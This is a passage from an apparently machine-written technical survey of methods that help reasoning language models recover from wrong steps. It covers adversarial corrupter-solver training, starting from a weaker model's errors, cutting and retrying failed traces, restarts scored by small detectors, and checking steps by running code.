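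2. The model writes a correct solution, and the program keeps none, a quarter, half or three-quarters of it.
3. In the corrupting role, the model rewrites the next tenth of the solution. Its prompt asks for a light edit in the same style that makes at least one mathematical statement false.
4. In the solving role, the model continues from the corrupted text without any warning.
5. The solver earns 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise, and the corrupter earns the reverse.

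Training alternates between the roles, with five updates for each. As the solver improves, the corrupter has to find more effective errors.

At first, the solver almost never recovers on many problems, so all its attempts earn zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. If each attempt recovers with probability p, the chance of at least one recovery among G attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^G.

GASP uses groups of 64 attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of recovering, about half of the groups contain a recovery, but if the chance is 0.1 percent, only 6 percent do.

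To supply early successes, Li and colleagues show the model the clean and the corrupted passage together and ask for a repair of a few sentences. In the apple problem, after "23 − 20 = 13", it might write, "That should be 3, since 20 from 23 leaves 3." Training then raises the probability of this repair when only the corrupted passage is present:

objective = recovery reward + λ · log P(repair | corrupted text).

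The weight λ is small and shrinks to zero by the end of training. Li and colleagues argue that the benefit of one such update is roughly proportional to how likely the model already was to write the repair. The model therefore learns faster from a repair in its own wording than from one in a stronger model's wording, which it would almost never produce.

The table shows percentage scores before and after training. All four models are open-weight and have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Recovery means reaching the right answer to a GSM8K problem after GPT-5 has corrupted part of the solution. Diagnosis means finding the first wrong step in a given solution and explaining it correctly. The last column shows how the models scored when they received their own wrong solutions, labelled as incorrect, and tried again.

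| Model | Recovery | Diagnosis | Clean problems | Own wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.8 → 78.5 | 4.5 → 43.7 | 58.7 → 70.3 | 0.2 → 6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 10.2 → 79.7 | 6.2 → 46.8 | 67.9 → 72.4 | 0.2 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9 → 81.2 | 10.7 → 59.3 | 77.2 → 82.9 | 2.3 → 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 → 85.7 | 16.2 → 72.7 | 84.9 → 93.7 | 4.2 → 10.7 |

The recovery and diagnosis scores cover the full benchmarks. On problems that the models already solved reliably, recovery reached 95.6 to 98.7 percent. Both the repairs and the adapting corrupter improved recovery. On the full benchmarks, recovery was only 19.6 to 34.4 percent without the repairs, 26.5 to 46.4 percent with repairs written by GPT-5, and 23.1 to 40.2 percent when the corrupter did not learn.

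Models trained against their own corruptions could also recover from the ones in the test, which GPT-5 wrote. Training against GPT-5's corruptions instead gave slightly worse results. The skill also carried over partly to other tasks. Qwen3-4B was trained only on mathematics, but its score for diagnosing faulty code rose from 5.1 to 29.8 percent. All four models also coped better with reworded questions.

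Li and colleagues still did not test the kinds of bad step that did the most damage in the injection studies, which were long stretches of reasoning about another question and openings that misstate the problem. GPT-5's corruptions were also local, plausible edits to otherwise correct solutions.

After training, the models recovered from most planted errors but fixed only 6 to 11 percent of their own wrong answers (last column of the table), even when told the answers were wrong. The problems they had answered wrongly were harder, so the comparison is uneven, but the gap resembles the one Wu and colleagues found.

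The low starting scores are also puzzling, because R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-8B recovered from distractors most of the time in Li and Goyal's tests. GPT-5's subtle edits may be harder to notice than those distractors. The models may also have run out of tokens, since GASP's training allowed only 1,024 per continuation and reasoning models often need several times that. If the tests had the same limit, part of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner.

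### Starting from a weaker model's errors

A simpler method needs no corrupter. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, start each attempt with the opening of a wrong solution by a much smaller model. They avoid a shortage of successes by adjusting how much of the wrong solution each problem includes. If ρ is that fraction and a is the share of attempts that recover, then after each round

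new ρ = ρ + 0.2 · (a − 0.75),

with ρ kept between 0 and 0.5. If 15 of 16 attempts recover, the next round includes about 4 percentage points more of the wrong solution.

In one example, the task is to add up all possible enrolments between 150 and 200, given that the students can be divided into six equal groups when one is absent. The supplied text includes only 193 and 199, for a total of 392. The trained model recalculates the allowed range, finds all nine values and answers 1,575.

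Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on five benchmarks rose from 39.6 percent with ordinary GRPO to 42.2 percent, and the 8-billion-parameter version's rose from 43.0 to 44.9 percent. Correct openings from the same small model lowered the scores, so the gain did not come merely from starting partway through.

Surprisingly, the small model's errors also worked better than the trained model's own, which gave 40.7 percent. But the model's own errors came from before its training. They lowered its accuracy most at first and then lost much of their effect as it improved, which is a reason to collect new ones throughout training, as SCoRe does.

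Xu and colleagues tested only clean problems, so the gains could come from fewer mistakes, better recovery or simply more reasoning. Responses were nearly twice as long during training, and each training step took 37 percent longer. Gains were larger in ALFWorld, the household game, where the method starts an agent with a weaker model's actions. In unfamiliar settings, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate was 88.1 percent with the method, compared with 79.9 percent with ordinary GRPO.

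*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that training on openings from failed attempts improves recovery from early mistakes. To test recovery, it cuts one of the model's own wrong responses at nine points between 10 and 90 percent of its length, for each model and question, and generates 32 continuations from each point.

### Cutting a failed trace and continuing

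Developers can also remove the bad text without changing the model. To find where to cut, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at competition problems and let the model continue 16 times from each of ten points. In the examples they show, the model often succeeded when it continued from early points, but its success rate later dropped sharply and stayed low. A good place to cut is before that drop but late enough to keep the useful work.

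UPTURN adds two very small networks to the reasoning model. One estimates whether a finished answer is right, and flags attempts that score below 0.4 or end without an answer. The other chooses a paragraph break in the flagged attempt. UPTURN then deletes everything after that break, closes the model's response, adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." and lets the model answer again.

In training, the program tried eight cuts per failed attempt, generated eight continuations from each, and rewarded each cut by how many of its continuations were correct. The network that chooses the cut therefore does not have to identify the mistake.

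Words such as "Wait" worked much better as a user message than inside the model's own response, where they hardly improved on continuing from where the response was cut off. Even an empty user message helped. This fits Tsui's finding that models correct mistakes more readily when those mistakes are not part of their own unfinished response.

With UPTURN, the share of correct answers rose from 37.1 to 55.3 percent across four reasoning models and six sets of mathematics problems. When the checking network also picked one answer per question, 16 attempts with corrections scored 63.0 percent, compared with 52.0 percent for 32 ordinary attempts. Under the same token limit, Reflexion averaged 43.6 percent on the three models tested with both methods, compared with 59.8 percent for UPTURN.

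However, much of UPTURN's advantage probably comes from helping the model finish within the token limit. The main tests allowed 8,192 tokens per attempt, and on one set Qwen3-4B's attempts averaged about 7,700, so many must have hit the limit before answering. A request to be concise helps the model finish even if its reasoning contains no error. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit, the advantage disappeared for both Qwen3 models and shrank to 7.0 points for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

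Redoing attempts that were already right lowered accuracy only slightly. Redoing every attempt gave 55.2 percent accuracy, while redoing only the wrong ones would have given 55.9. The 0.7-point loss equals roughly 2 percent of the answers that were already right. It is probably small because cutting off a correct solution partway leaves a correct beginning. On one benchmark, 16 attempts took 477 seconds without corrections and 790 seconds with them, while 32 attempts without corrections took 931 seconds.

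### Restarting from a clean context

The most thorough way to remove wrong steps is to delete the whole attempt and start again from the question, but this also throws away correct work. Jeon and colleagues tested full restarts with the same checking network and found that they did worse on average than cutting at the learned position, even though the new attempt had the full token limit.

Its advantage is that it tolerates a poor detector. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a detector flags a share s of wrong answers and a share q of right ones. If every flagged answer triggers one new attempt, the new accuracy is

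p(1 − q) + [pq + (1 − p)s]·p = p + p(1 − p)(s − q).

Restarting helps whenever the detector is more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one. If the model starts at 60 percent accuracy and the detector flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, accuracy rises to about 77 percent. If the detector flags at random, accuracy stays at 60 percent and restarting only wastes computation. In ordinary self-critique, by contrast, false alarms often lowered accuracy.

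The gain is small when p is close to 0, since a new attempt will probably fail too. A restart cannot help if the error comes from the question or from faulty tool data that the new attempt will receive again. Deleting the text doesn't undo actions an agent has already taken.

### Separate detectors

UPTURN's checking network shows that a detector can be small and trained on little data. It has 66,000 trainable parameters and was trained on 2,874 answers labelled right or wrong, though it also needs a frozen language model with 0.6 billion parameters to process the text. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same benchmark, it scored the right one higher 96 percent of the time.

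That is far above the 50 to 56 percent that Theron measured for models' stated confidence in their own steps, but judging a finished answer is easier than finding a bad step. A detector that compares answers to different questions can also do well by recognising which questions are hard. Still, this detector usually picked a right answer when at least one of the 32 attempts was right, though it could ignore every attempt that had run out of space.

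The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. When the alarm only adds doubt to the model's text, as in Theron's experiments, too many false alarms cancel the benefit. In UPTURN, redoing everything did little harm because a new continuation from a sound beginning usually succeeded. Randomised backtracking also limits the damage from a wrong score, because the search can return to a step it has removed.

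### Checking steps by running code

A program can check a step without relying on the model's judgement. If the model writes "23 − 20 = 13", a calculator returns 3, and the program can insert that result before the next step. This should work even on errors that the model would repeat each time it checked, which Wu and colleagues found hardest to remove through training.

The best measurements come from programming. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 chose better database queries when given the result of running each candidate. Running the candidates takes extra time and requires a safe place to do it.

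Running code tests only what someone has written as code. A calculator will confirm that 3 + 16 = 19 even if the cafeteria in the question bought 6 apples, not 16. Running code can also reject a correct step, such as when the model rounds two-thirds to 0.67 and the program requires an exact match. Tests that the model writes itself are riskier still, as Reflexion's false failures on MBPP showed. When a check fails, it is therefore better to compare the step, the test and the question than to delete the step automatically.
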